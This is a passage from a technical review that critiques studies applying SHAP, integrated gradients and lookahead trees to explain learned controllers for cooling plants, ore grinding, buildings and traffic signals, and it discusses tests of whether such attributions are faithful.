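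The fixed-speed compressor seems to start when its setpoint passes about 50%, so the size of a feature's contribution may not reflect its effect on the machine. A feature that raises the setpoint from 0.49 to 0.51 contributes only 0.02 but starts a 30 kW machine, while one that raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 contributes 0.3 and leaves the compressor running as before.

The network also contains an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries information from one time step to the next, so the same seven readings can lead to different setpoints depending on what came before. Bezold and colleagues nevertheless describe the policy as Markovian, meaning that the action depends only on the current state.

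Their scores cover only the current readings, and they don't report what the controller's memory contained during the calculation. If it was empty, the scores describe a controller that has just restarted. If it wasn't, earlier readings influenced the output but received no score. The pressure scores grew while the pressure was changing, which may be a sign of this, because a controller without memory would respond to 7.8 bar the same way whether the pressure was steady or falling.

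An engineer could include the memory as an eighth feature and replace its contents with those saved at other moments. Computing exact Shapley values would then take 256 runs for each baseline state, so the engineer would not need to sample subsets.

### A cooling system with 36 inputs

Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, studied a metal-processing plant's central cooling system, which has three separate water circuits. The first cools the production equipment and gives up its heat through two heat exchangers. The second supplies colder water from two chillers. The third collects the heat from both and carries it to six cooling towers, which release it into the outside air.

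The controller ran in a simulation of the real plant, which Lademann and colleagues note is still usual for industrial energy systems. According to *AI control makes industrial cooling more energy efficient*, the group builds its simulators from technical specifications and measurements, some of them from temporary sensors. Any error in those data can affect what the controller learns.

Every two minutes the controller receives 18 temperatures, 15 operating states (such as which pumps are on), the outdoor temperature, the humidity and the electricity price. It switches 11 machines on or off and positions two valves. Energy costs were 29% lower than under the conventional rules in the training year and 15.7% lower in the following year.

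Stobert and colleagues used KernelSHAP, with baseline states from a whole simulated year, to explain the controller's decisions on one hot September day from the training period. They concentrated on chiller 2, which the controller used quite differently from how the old rules had used it. The highest-scoring feature was the temperature of the water returning from the production equipment. Surprisingly, warmer return water made the chiller less likely to run, while warmer water entering heat exchanger 1 from the cooling towers made it more likely to run.

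They explain that the gap between the two temperatures determines how much heat the exchanger can remove. If the returning water is at 30 °C and the tower water is at 22 °C, the 8-degree gap lets the towers cool it without a chiller, which engineers call free cooling. If the tower water warms to 29 °C, the exchanger transfers very little heat. They conclude that the controller has learned to use free cooling first. A single score for the gap would have made this easier to see than two scores with opposite signs.

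The explanation is plausible but doesn't quite match the plant. Heat exchanger 1 cools the production circuit and chiller 2 cools the separate chilled-water circuit, so free cooling in one can't directly replace the chiller in the other. Some equipment uses both circuits, which may link the two. Alternatively, the network may use the exchanger's temperatures as a proxy for something else, since temperatures throughout the plant probably follow the same daily cycle. Changing one temperature in the simulator and letting the others respond would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study did not include this test.

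The states of cooling towers 4 and 1 were also among the most important features, but the controller had set those states itself at an earlier step. An operator who learns that chiller 2 started because tower 4 was off still doesn't know why tower 4 was off.

Weather and electricity price scored low for chiller 2 and for the rest of the system, and Stobert and colleagues conclude that internal temperatures matter more than external information. But KernelSHAP measures only a feature's direct effect. The weather affects how well the towers cool the water, and its score excludes any effect it has through the water temperatures, as with the substation voltage in the earlier example.

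The price doesn't affect the temperatures physically, so its low score is better evidence that the controller makes little use of it. But a price close to the yearly average would score low anyway. Stobert and colleagues suggest using the scores to choose a smaller set of inputs and retraining the controller. They recognise that this would require scores from other seasons, because scores from a September day can't show which inputs matter during a frost.

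### Explaining the model inside an optimiser

An optimiser's action comes from a search, so there may be no policy network to explain. Early work on buildings instead explained the model the search uses. In model predictive control, a program uses a model to predict how the system will behave over the next few hours and searches for the best sequence of actions. It carries out only the first action, then repeats the search with new readings.

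In *Interpretable Data-Driven Model Predictive Control of Building Energy Systems using SHAP*, Henkel, Kasperski and colleagues (2024) applied KernelSHAP to the neural networks inside a model predictive controller. They had found only three earlier papers that applied such explanation methods to the control of building energy systems. Their test case was a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. One network predicted the change in room temperature and another the heat pump's electricity use. They trained each network once on data from an ordinary rule-based controller and once on data in which the target temperature varied at random.

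The scores revealed two faults in the networks trained on the ordinary data. In one network, running the heat pump harder lowered the predicted change in room temperature, which is physically wrong. The other had learned to associate a cool room with low electricity use, probably because the old controller lowered the target temperature when the residents were out. That network was imitating the old controller instead of learning how the house behaves. The networks trained on the varied data had neither fault, and the controller that used them performed better.

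Henkel and colleagues also removed the time-of-day and day-of-week inputs, which had low scores. This improved control in spring and made little difference in the coldest weeks.

This is one of the clearer practical successes for attribution, because the scores revealed a modelling error that engineers could fix. But the scores explain only the network's predictions. If the heat pump starts at six in the morning, the reason may be that electricity is cheap at that hour or that a comfort limit applies from seven, and neither is part of the network.

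### How the best setpoint moves

Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, explained the optimiser's recommendation itself. Their machine crushes ore between two heavy rolls that turn towards each other under hydraulic pressure. The optimiser recommends a pressure and a roll speed, written together as p, that minimise

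L = w₁ · (throughput − its target)² + w₂ · (D80 − its target)²

where D80 is a measure of fineness, the particle size that 80% of the product falls below. A physics-based model predicts the throughput and D80. The optimiser has 22 input features, written together as s. Twenty of them give the percentage of the incoming ore that passes through each of 20 sieve sizes, and the rest are single numbers such as the production targets.

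KernelSHAP would have to repeat the optimisation for every sampled subset. Darm and colleagues avoid this with some calculus. At the best setting p*, no small change in p can reduce L, so the slope is zero:

∂L/∂p = 0 at (p*, s)

If an input changes slightly, p* has to move so that the slope stays at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to s gives

H · ∂p*/∂s + ∂²L/∂p∂s = 0, and so ∂p*/∂s = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂p∂s

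Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to p, which describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The formula follows from the implicit function theorem and requires H to have an inverse. If pressure and speed could trade off against each other without changing the loss, no single setting would be best, and the formula would fail because H would have no inverse.

As a simplified example, suppose only fineness matters and each extra bar of pressure p makes the product 4 micrometres (µm) finer. The predicted size is c − 4p, where c depends on the ore, and the target is t, so L = (c − 4p − t)². Then H = ∂²L/∂p² = 32 and ∂²L/∂p∂t = 8, which gives ∂p*/∂t = −8/32 = −0.25. If the target becomes 10 µm coarser, the best pressure p* falls by 2.5 bar.

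In the full model the sensitivity changes from one operating point to another. Darm and colleagues therefore add it up along a straight line from an earlier operating point s⁰ to the current one:

φᵢ = (sᵢ − s⁰ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂p*/∂sᵢ (s⁰ + α(s − s⁰)) dα

This method is called GradientSHAP, but with a single baseline its formula is the same as for integrated gradients. The scores for pressure are in bar and add up to the recommended change.

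The straight line makes more physical sense here than it would in a power grid. If a mine blends two ores in equal amounts, the share of the blend that passes each sieve is the average of the two ores' shares, so every point on the line describes a possible ore. KernelSHAP can mix the sieve values of two ores so that less material passes a large sieve than a smaller one, which is impossible.

### Agreement and speed

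Darm and colleagues compared their scores with those from KernelSHAP for 72 pairs of operating points. The correlation was above 0.99 for all single-number inputs except the product target, and the two methods gave almost identical average scores for the 20 sieve sizes.

This confirms that the calculus is right for these cases, but they were probably easy. Two or three points along the line were enough for stable scores, which suggests the best setpoint responds almost linearly. In theory, both methods give the same scores when the response is linear. Larger changes in the ore or the targets would be a harder test.

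| Method | Samples or points | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 10 | 20.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 100 | 38.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,000 | 362.9 |
| Path method | 2 | 7.7 |
| Path method | 3 | 8.0 |
| Path method | 5 | 8.6 |

The path method's reported speedup of more than 40 times is relative to KernelSHAP at 1,000 samples. But Darm and colleagues consider KernelSHAP stable at about 100 samples, and their method is 4.4 to 4.9 times as fast as that version. If an operator reviews the setpoints every few minutes, a 38-second wait may be acceptable too.

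Going from two points to five adds only 0.9 seconds, so most of the 7.7 seconds is fixed overhead, which Darm and colleagues attribute to compiling the code. If the software could reuse the compiled code, later explanations might take a second or two, which would increase the advantage.

### A change of 3 bar and what three experts thought of it

In the study's example, the throughput target falls from 280 to 270 tonnes an hour and the fineness target rises from 1,450 to 1,460 µm, which allows a coarser product. The incoming ore is also slightly coarser. The optimiser lowers the pressure from 125 to 122 bar and the speed from 88% to 87% of the maximum. (Darm and colleagues altered the figures for confidentiality but kept their relationships.)

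The coarser target accounts for −3.5 bar and the coarser ore for +0.5 bar, for a net change of −3 bar. These two values explain the fall in pressure to an operator who knows that the ore has become coarser and might expect the pressure to rise. The lower throughput target accounts for the drop in speed.

The scores explain the change since the earlier operating point, but not why 122 bar is a good setting. If an error in the optimiser's model had already made the pressure too high at 125 bar, the explanation would look just as convincing.

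In the comparison with KernelSHAP, the product target is the one exception to the high correlations, and Darm and colleagues label it as independent of pressure. If they mean the fineness target, that label conflicts with the example, in which the fineness target moves the pressure by 3.5 bar.

A language model, GPT-5, turns the scores into text. Its one-sentence summary attributes the reductions in pressure and speed to both the lower throughput and the coarser product, but the detailed breakdown attributes none of the pressure change to the throughput target. An operator who read only the summary could wrongly conclude that the throughput target contributed to the pressure change.

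Darm and colleagues asked two process engineers and a specialist in grinding rolls for informal feedback. The three found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but they tended to read only the summary, skipping the detailed breakdowns and looking for the recommendation. One, who had no background in SHAP, found the section on the raw values unclear. The experts also preferred percentages of the maximum to raw units, and rounded values such as 165 bar to more precise ones such as 166.8 bar.

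Darm and colleagues then removed the raw scores and put a one-sentence summary first, which makes the accuracy of that sentence much more important. Rounding can also distort small changes. If setpoints are rounded to the nearest 5 bar, a move from 125 to 122 looks like a drop of 5, so the text should round the change separately from the setpoint.

The paper's conclusion mentions feedback from operators, but the paper doesn't describe any of the three experts as a plant operator. Darm and colleagues plan a formal user study.

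### When the machine is at its limit

The path method works only when the best setting is inside the operating limits. Darm and colleagues chose scenarios where this was true and left the others to future work. This is a serious gap for operators, because a machine at its limit is often the one that needs attention.

Suppose the simplified grinding machine would do best at 130 bar but can't go above 125. Its product is then 20 µm coarser than the target. The slope of the loss is no longer zero at the chosen setting, and the condition becomes

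∂L/∂p + λ = 0

The multiplier λ measures how quickly the loss would fall if the limit were raised. Here λ is 160 per bar and the total loss is 400. Slightly coarser ore leaves the pressure at the 125 bar limit, so the true sensitivity to every feature is zero, as it was for the capped compressor. The formula for interior solutions would still give −0.25 bar per µm for the target, which is wrong here.

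The operator needs to know which limit is constraining the machine, how much it worsens the result and what would move the machine off that limit. The multiplier helps with the first two. For the third, an engineer can search for the smallest change in the inputs that would give the solution the user expected, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) proposes. On the simplified machine, the pressure would no longer be at its limit if the target were more than 20 µm coarser.

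Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, build explanations of model predictive control around these limits. In one example, a greenhouse is at 22 °C and has an upper limit of 25 °C. The forecast shows strong sun, which would heat the greenhouse to 28 °C three steps later, so the controller starts cooling now. An attribution limited to current readings would have to explain the cooling by the 22 °C reading, which is within the limit.

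The method uses the multipliers to find the limit that matters most, then solves the problem again without the action to check whether the system would break that limit. It also uses a map of physical causes and patterns from past data. The explanations received scores from 0 to 1 for how well they matched human-written reference answers.

| System | Their method | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
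| Greenhouse | 0.478 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Building | 0.394 | 0.225 | 0.206 |
| Chemical process | 0.406 | 0.356 | 0.308 |

The lead is much smaller for the chemical process, where leaving out the patterns from past data even raised the score slightly, to 0.415. Experts rated the explanations 3.43 out of 5 for clarity and 3.08 for usefulness, but agreed poorly with one another. Part of the gap is also due to the inputs the attribution methods received. An engineer can include forecasts among the features, as Bezold and colleagues did, so that SHAP can assign them importance. A limit is harder to include because it is part of the optimisation problem, not the readings.

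LIME's explanations can also predict values that break the limits. Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, give an example in which the optimiser maximises the sum of two quantities, x₁ and x₂, while keeping 4x₁ + 4.1x₂ at or below 10. They fitted a separate linear model to each quantity, and the two predictions together used 11.7, which is 17% over the limit. The true solution is x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 0, because x₁ uses less of the limit per unit, but the linear models predicted about 0.45 and 2.4.

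Separate explanations of pressure and speed could imply a combination that the machine can't run. Otto and colleagues reduce the problem by fitting the linear models together and penalising predictions that break a constraint or disagree with the predicted objective. They tested this on routing and packing problems, not on industrial plants.

### When a forecast feeds the optimiser

Many plants forecast prices or demand first and then optimise, so a feature can change the forecast a great deal without changing the decision. Suppose a factory charges a battery in the cheapest hour of the night, and the forecast price is €40 per megawatt-hour at three o'clock and €60 at five. If a report of windy weather lowers the five o'clock price to €41, an attribution for the forecast gives the weather a large score, but the battery still charges at three. If another input then lowers that price from €41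 to €39, the battery charges at five, even though the input gets a small score.

Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, replace the forecast with the value of the decision in the Shapley calculation. For a set S of known features, they define

v(S) = U(decision based on S; y) − U(decision based on the average forecast; y)

where U is the profit or other objective, and y is what actually happened. If the real prices turned out to be €50 at three and €35 at five, the switch saved €15 per megawatt-hour, and the features share that amount. A feature can also get a negative score if it tended to lead to worse decisions.

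The real prices are not available when the operator decides, so Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues also calculate a version in which y is the full forecast. This version shows how much each feature improves the decision if the forecast is right. An engineer can compare the two versions later. If a feature scores well in advance but badly afterwards, the engineer has a reason to check the forecasting model.

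In tests on battery storage and ambulance coverage, a feature's score for the forecast was often a poor guide to its value for the decision. That value also depended on the optimiser's settings. A price forecast is of little use if the battery is too small to take advantage of it, so an engineer who installs a larger battery should recalculate the scores even if the forecasting model stays the same.

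## Traffic signals and the effects of an action over time

A signal controller chooses which streams of traffic at a junction get a green light. Streams that don't cross, such as northbound and southbound cars going straight, can move together, and engineers call each combination a phase. Chen and colleagues cite a review in which 62% of studies let the controller choose the next phase and its duration. Another 32% had it adjust a repeating cycle, for example by giving one phase a larger share of the cycle.

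In the same review, queue length was the most common input (38%), followed by the current phase (11%) and the number of vehicles (10%). The detectors that measure queues and count vehicles may cover only the last stretch of road before the stop line, so the state can leave out cars further back.

These readings constrain one another, as voltages do. A controller with four phases often receives the current phase as four numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. KernelSHAP can mix two states so that two phases appear green at once, or a lane has eight queuing cars but only three cars in total. Scoring the four phase numbers as a group removes the first problem but not the second.

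### What the scores showed at simulated junctions

In an early study, *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla used real traffic data to train a controller for a simulated roundabout with 11 phases. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cumulative waiting time was 728 seconds with this controller, compared with 2,594 and 3,262 seconds with two fixed timings. Rizzo and colleagues used SHAP to estimate how the detector readings affected the controller's choice of phase. Detectors on busy approaches scored higher than those on quiet ones.

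The low scores are hard to interpret. A detector on a quiet road, like the compressor's trip signal, could have a low average score even if the controller turned the light green as soon as a car arrived. Scores for the moments when a car is waiting there would show whether the controller responds to the detector.

*Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan, 2021) applies SHAP to a Q-learning controller, which estimates the future reward of each signal phase and picks the phase with the highest estimate. The controller reduced waiting time by 28% and travel time by 21% compared with fixed timing, which can't respond to traffic. Hickling and colleagues report that the SHAP scores showed how queue length affected the controller's decisions, and that Schreiber's team found these decisions reasonable.

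According to Hickling and colleagues, the researchers themselves judged the scores in both studies. They checked that the controller responds to traffic, which almost any controller that had learned its task would do.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MARLens*, built a tool for examining several controllers together. They tested it on four linked junctions in a simulation where all traffic goes straight ahead. Each junction has its own controller, which chooses every 10 seconds between a green light for north–south and one for west–east traffic. The reward at each junction is

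r = −(number of queuing cars) − 2 · (1 if the phase changed, otherwise 0)

Each controller has two networks. The actor chooses the phase from the readings at its own junction. The critic estimates future reward from the readings and actions at all four junctions, and its estimates guide the actor's training. The tool shows SHAP scores for these networks, along with decision trees that imitate them.

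One of the researchers who tried the tool wanted to know why junction A0 had given west–east traffic a green light when the queues in both directions were similar. She saw that the critic's estimate depended mainly on a neighbouring junction, A1, where the west–east light was also green. She concluded that A0 had chosen the same direction to avoid disrupting A1. But this was a test run after training, so the actor used only its own junction's readings to choose, not the critic. The critic's score for A1 was therefore not the reason for this choice, although the actor may have learned during training to choose phases that suit neighbouring junctions.

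Another expert looked at a training run in which two controllers kept the west–east light green throughout while north–south traffic jammed. West–east traffic flowed so freely that this run had the lowest average speed loss of any, which could have been mistaken for success. At one of these junctions, the jammed north–south road had the highest SHAP score. If the controller chooses west–east however long the north–south queue is, the queue can't be driving the choice, though an operator might take the score as a sign that the controller was responding to the jam. The high score probably came from the critic, whose estimate of future reward should fall as the queue grows.

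The same expert found a few cars stuck at junction B1 during the test run. The tree that imitated B1's actor used only the queue on a different road, which was empty. The reward formula helps explain why the cars were stuck, because a car that has waited ten minutes counts the same as one that has just stopped. The expert suggested adding waiting time to the reward or limiting how long a phase can last.

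Six researchers who had helped define what MARLens should do each tried it for about an hour. A group of traffic-engineering students (Zhang and colleagues report both 10 and 12) then rated it above 5.7 out of 7 on every question. The ratings measure the students' opinions of the tool, not whether they understood the controllers correctly. No traffic-centre staff took part.

In the more recent *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) look for explanations inside the network. They use its attention weights, which determine how strongly it combines information about each lane with information about each phase, and report that the weights agree with established principles of traffic engineering. This makes the weights plausible, but it doesn't show how much the choice of phase would change if a queue were shorter. Engineers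 could also use a controller that people can read directly, since *Learning an interpretable traffic signal control policy* found that a simple polynomial can work as well as a neural network.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

The researcher who used A0's critic to explain A0's choice had confused a prediction with an action. Beechey and colleagues argue that this kind of confusion is common. They list the studies by Rizzo and Schreiber among earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning, and object that such work often does not make clear what the scores explain. This mistake is especially easy to make with a Q-learning controller, because each of its outputs is a prediction of future reward. A score for one output explains that prediction, not the choice between phases.

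Beechey and colleagues therefore separate three things that an engineer might want to explain. They introduced the approach in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and extended it in 2025. All three explanations use the ordinary Shapley formula, but each defines v(S), the value when the controller or an observer knows only the features in a set S, differently:

- **Behaviour** is what the controller does. Here v(S) = E[ π(X, a) | X_S = x_S ], the average probability of action a over the states that share the known readings.
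- **Outcome** is how well the controller performs. Here v(S) is the expected total reward if the controller uses those average probabilities whenever it is in the current state and its normal policy in every other state.
- **Prediction** is an estimate of that performance. Here v(S) = E[ V̂(X) | X_S = x_S ], where V̂ is the future reward that a critic or an outside observer expects.

In these formulas, x is the current state, and X is a state drawn from those the policy visits. Removing a reading affects a prediction directly, but it affects the outcome only by changing what the controller does.

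For example, suppose six cars are waiting in queue 1 and four in queue 2, with one lane each. The controller gives the longer queue a green light until it clears, then gives the other queue a green light. One car crosses every two seconds, no new cars arrive, and switching takes no time. Whichever queue goes first, the ten cars leave after 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 seconds, so the total delay is 110 car-seconds.

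Suppose also that in past operation queue 2 always had four cars, while queue 1 had six half the time and two the other half. Without the reading for queue 1, the probability of serving it first is 0.5. With the reading, the probability is 1, so queue 1 scores 0.5 for behaviour. The delay is 110 either way, so queue 1 scores zero for outcome.

The prediction score for queue 1 is −34, which differs from its other two scores. The total delay is 110 with six cars in queue 1 and would be 42 with only two. An observer who didn't know the length of queue 1 would expect the average, 76. Learning that it has six cars raises the expected delay by 34, and the reward is the negative of the delay. Queue 2 never varies in this example, so it scores zero on all three.

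Now suppose queue 1 fills two lanes, so its cars cross in pairs. Serving it first gives a total delay of 68 car-seconds, and serving it second gives 92. Without the reading, the controller would serve it first half the time, and the delay would average 80. The reading therefore reduces the delay by 12 car-seconds.

| Queue 1 | Behaviour (probability) | Outcome (car-seconds) | Prediction (car-seconds) |
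|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | +0.5 | 0 | −34 |
| Two lanes | +0.5 | +12 | −14 |

The behaviour score is the same at both junctions, although the reading improves traffic at only one of them. An engineer deciding which detector to repair first would need the outcome score. The signs in the second row are opposite because a long queue means more delay to come, but knowing about the queue helps the controller reduce that delay.

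Beechey and colleagues give an example from noughts and crosses. A perfect player faces a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected reward is zero in every state. Because no square helps to predict the result, all the prediction scores are zero. But when the opponent has two in a row, the player must block the third square or lose, and the two squares the opponent holds get the highest outcome scores. Similarly, if a signal controller always prevents a certain jam, a detector could be essential to the result without helping to predict it.

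Outcome scores take more work than the other two because finding out what a different action would have led to requires a simulator or a trained estimate, such as the explanation networks in FastSVERL. The examples with exact scores are all small, including a version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states.

An outcome score is defined by changing the controller's behaviour only in the current state, and a state made of many continuous readings may never occur again. A controller that acts every five seconds makes 720 decisions an hour, and one different decision will rarely change the total delay much. The outcome scores could therefore be tiny for a detector that the controller relies on all day. To find out how a permanently broken detector would affect delay, an engineer would do better to simulate the whole day without it.

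### How SPOT looks ahead

None of these scores shows the operator what is likely to happen next. Bezold and colleagues tracked attribution scores over time in their compressed-air study, but this only shows how the reasons for successive actions change. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) proposes simulating the actions the controller might take and showing the possible futures as a tree.

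The method, called SPOT, was tested at a simulated four-way junction with eight incoming lanes. The controller receives 21 numbers that describe the current phase, whether the minimum green time has passed, and the traffic in each lane. Every five seconds it chooses one of four phases, and each change includes two seconds of yellow. The reward is based on the change in cumulative waiting time. An operator is supposed to see the controller's recommendation and either follow or override it.

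SPOT builds the tree in four steps:

1. Start from the current state and draw 100 actions at random, using the policy's probabilities.
2. Make one branch for each different action and label it with the number of times that action came up.
3. Simulate each of these actions for one time step, which gives a new state at the end of each branch.
4. Repeat the process from each new state until the tree is three actions deep.

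With four possible phases, the full tree covers 15 seconds and has at most 84 future states. For each state, SPOT can record the immediate reward and the critic's estimate of future reward.

SPOT then compares two paths. One follows the most frequently drawn action at every level, and the other starts with the second most frequent action and follows the most frequent one after that. SPOT checks each path for trends in the rewards, the critic's estimates, the policy's confidence, the queues and other quantities. Each kind of evidence adds a vote for or against the controller's choice. SPOT converts the total into one of three labels, TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE, and adds a short paragraph of reasons.

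Some of these design choices could distort the result. The policy network gives the exact probability of each phase, so drawing 100 samples mainly adds noise. An action with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the tree. This matters most when the controller gives a high probability to the wrong action, because the better action may then be one it almost never chooses. Even if the better action appears, SPOT compares it with the controller's choice only if it ranks second.

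Some controllers, such as Schreiber's, estimate rewards instead of probabilities. Gozlan and Goldman convert these estimates to probabilities with the exponential formula used for logits, so the probabilities depend on the units of the estimates. If two phases have estimated delays of 100 and 106 seconds, the phase with the shorter delay has a probability of 99.8%. If the engineer measures the same delays in minutes, its probability is 52.5%.

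The trend labels have a similar problem because they use the same thresholds for every sequence, whatever its units. A change counts as small if it is at least 20% of the critic's estimate at the start of the tree, and as large if it is more than 60%. If that estimate is −10, a change has to be at least 2 to count. The policy's confidence can never change by more than 1, so it would always look flat.

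### The blocked lane

Gozlan and Goldman designed their main test to show something SHAP would miss. Ten minutes into a simulated hour, at step 120, they stopped a vehicle in the northbound lane for ten minutes, upstream of the area the sensors cover. Cars queued behind it where the sensors couldn't detect them, so the readings for that lane still showed light traffic.

At step 122 the controller strongly favoured keeping the current phase. SPOT gave the label INTERVENE and recommended another phase that it predicted would reduce waiting time. At step 172, with the lane still blocked, the label was TRUST. For comparison, Gozlan and Goldman show a SHAP plot for step 122. It scores the readings behind the controller's choice but does not show the hidden queue.

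They conclude that SPOT can reveal later effects of a problem that an explanation of a single time step misses. The SHAP plot can't show a queue that no sensor has measured. The attribution can still be correct, as with the faulty sensor at bus 17. A lookahead method could in principle also show whether another phase would have been better.

SPOT's policy and critic use the same 21 readings as the controller. Gozlan and Goldman acknowledge that the blocked lane appears to have light traffic at every level of the tree, so neither the simulated readings nor the critic's estimates can show the hidden queue directly. The only other source of information about the queue is the simulator, which calculates how the vehicles move and how long they wait.

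The 21 readings don't give the position of every car, so the simulator needs more information to continue from the current moment. In this test the road was a simulation, so SPOT could have started from a complete copy of it, including the stopped vehicle and the cars behind it. If so, SPOT used information that the controller didn't receive. An operator at a real junction usually wouldn't have that information either, and one who got it from a camera or a driver's call would already know about the blockage. If SPOT instead started from the sensor readings alone, its simulated road had no blocked lane, and the advice to intervene had some other cause.

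The timing also makes the blockage a doubtful explanation. Step 122 comes only ten seconds after the vehicle stopped. Even with 600 cars an hour in that lane, fewer than two would have reached the vehicle by then, and only about four by the end of the 15 seconds that the tree covers, so the hidden queue could hardly have had much effect. By step 172 the queue had been growing for more than four minutes, yet SPOT's recommendation to the operator was to trust the controller.

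That later advice may have been right. A green light can't release cars stuck behind a stopped vehicle, so it may make sense to give the time to other directions. The controller might do this anyway, because the blocked lane appears almost empty. In that case the missing information would do little harm until the vehicle moved and the queue reached the junction all at once.

The evidence that the advice at step 122 was right comes from SPOT's own tree, which predicts less waiting after the recommended phase. A direct test would be to run the hour twice from step 122, once with each phase, and compare the waiting times. Running the hour again without the stopped vehicle would show whether SPOT would still have advised the operator to intervene.

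Two decisions out of 720 are also too few to estimate how often SPOT is wrong. If it recommended intervening in 5% of ordinary decisions, an operator would get 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. Engineers could measure this rate by recording the label at every step over many hours of normal traffic. They would also need to vary the place, time and length of the blockage, since Gozlan and Goldman show only one scenario. SPOT's mathematical guarantee is only that, with enough samples, the most frequent action is the one to which the policy assigns the highest probability, and that action may still be a bad one.

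No operators have used SPOT yet, but Gozlan and Goldman plan user studies. Operators would get a new recommendation every five seconds, leaving them little time to read a paragraph about each one and decide whether to override it. SPOT might be more useful for reviewing an hour of difficult traffic afterwards, when engineers can reconstruct where the cars were. It might also suit slower systems such as a power grid, where operators have minutes to compare remedies.

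## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the controller

Most of the studies so far checked whether the attribution scores made engineering sense. This measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what a knowledgeable person expects. Fidelity is how correctly the explanation describes what the controller computes, and an explanation can have either quality without the other. Scores that rank tank pressure first look right for a compressor controller, even if the network follows the time of day. The odd scores of the undertrained compressor controller may have correctly revealed a bad policy.

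Testing fidelity therefore requires experiments on the controller itself.

### Removing the top-scored inputs

In a removal test, an engineer replaces the inputs with their baseline values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly.

Take an invented controller for a cooling pump, which sets the speed above idle in percentage points:

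f(a, b, c, d) = 40 · max(a, b) + 25c + 5d

Here a and b are the temperatures of two bearings, c is the machine's load and d is the room temperature. Each runs from 0 (normal) to 1 (high), and all four are now at 1, so the output is 70. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 20 for each bearing, 25 for the load and 5 for the room temperature. The table compares this ranking with a faulty one that swaps the scores of the load and the room temperature.

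| Order of removal | Output after one | After two | After three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load, bearing, bearing, room | 45 | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| Room, bearing, bearing, load | 65 | 65 | 25 | 155 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 62.5 | 48.3 | 27.5 | 138.3 |

A lower sum is better. The Shapley ranking gets the lowest possible sum, and the faulty ranking does worse than a random order, so the test detects the error. An engineer needs the average in the last row to tell whether 95 is good.

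However, the test uses only the order of the scores. Scores of 60 for the load, 5 and 4 for the bearings and 1 for the room would also get 95, although they greatly exaggerate the load's effect. Removing inputs one at a time would be misleading too. If only one bearing returns to normal, the output stays at 70 because the other is still hot, so a tester might wrongly reject the score of 20 for each bearing.

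The test result also depends on the values that replace the removed readings. If the test uses the same baseline as the attribution, it can't show whether that baseline was a sensible choice. When a plant's readings are linked, replacing some of them may also give the controller a combination the plant can't produce. Retraining the controller without the removed reading avoids this problem, but the result describes a different controller.

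### Changing the action, with a control group

For a controller that picks from a list of actions, the usual test is whether changing a high-scored input changes the action. Suppose a second pump starts when the cooling controller's output exceeds 60. Returning the load to normal lowers the output to 45 and stops the second pump, but returning only one bearing or only the room temperature to normal leaves the pump running. An unchanged action is weak evidence against a score, because an input can affect the output without moving it across the threshold. When the output is just above a threshold, almost any change to the inputs changes the action.

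The test needs a control group of low-scored inputs, which the power-flow test in XRL-LLM lacked. The engineer changes high-scored and low-scored inputs by the same share of their normal range, lets a simulator update the linked readings, and counts how often the controller's action changes in each group. If changing a high-scored input changes the action in 24 of 30 states and changing a low-scored one does so in 21, the difference could easily be chance. If changing the low-scored input does so in only 9, the gap is 50 percentage points, give or take about 22.

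Even a clear gap shows only that the scores separate influential inputs from uninfluential ones in the states tested, not that an input scoring 20 has twice the influence of one scoring 10.

### Randomised weights, agreement and stability

Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and recalculates the scores. If the scores hardly change, they can't reflect what the controller learned. A method can pass this test and still be wrong, since passing only shows that its scores depend on the weights.

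With numerical readings, the test can also fail because Shapley values and integrated gradients tend to be large for any reading that is far from its baseline. If the voltage at bus 17 is 0.07 below its baseline and the other 32 voltages are 0.01 below theirs, a linear controller with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution would still give bus 17 the largest score about three times in four. A convincing bar chart may therefore mostly show which readings are unusual, which the operator can see without an attribution. Comparing the trained controller's scores with those of many randomised copies would show how much the training contributed.

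Several of the grid and plant studies relied on agreement between two attribution methods. Comparing methods helps when one is a fast approximation of the other, because it can reveal errors in the approximation. Otherwise, the two may agree but share a flaw, as in the microgrid study. Disagreement doesn't prove an error, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that different methods tend to give widely different results.

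A stability test makes tiny changes to the readings, within the sensors' normal noise, and checks whether the scores stay similar. The engineer should first repeat the calculation on identical readings, so as not to mistake KernelSHAP's sampling error for a response to the input. An operator will reasonably distrust a ranking that changes every few seconds while the plant is steady. But scores that never change also pass this test, and they are probably useless. A faithful attribution should change abruptly when the controller's behavior does. For example, the capped compressor's gradient correctly drops to zero as soon as the request reaches the limit.

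### Controllers whose reasons are known

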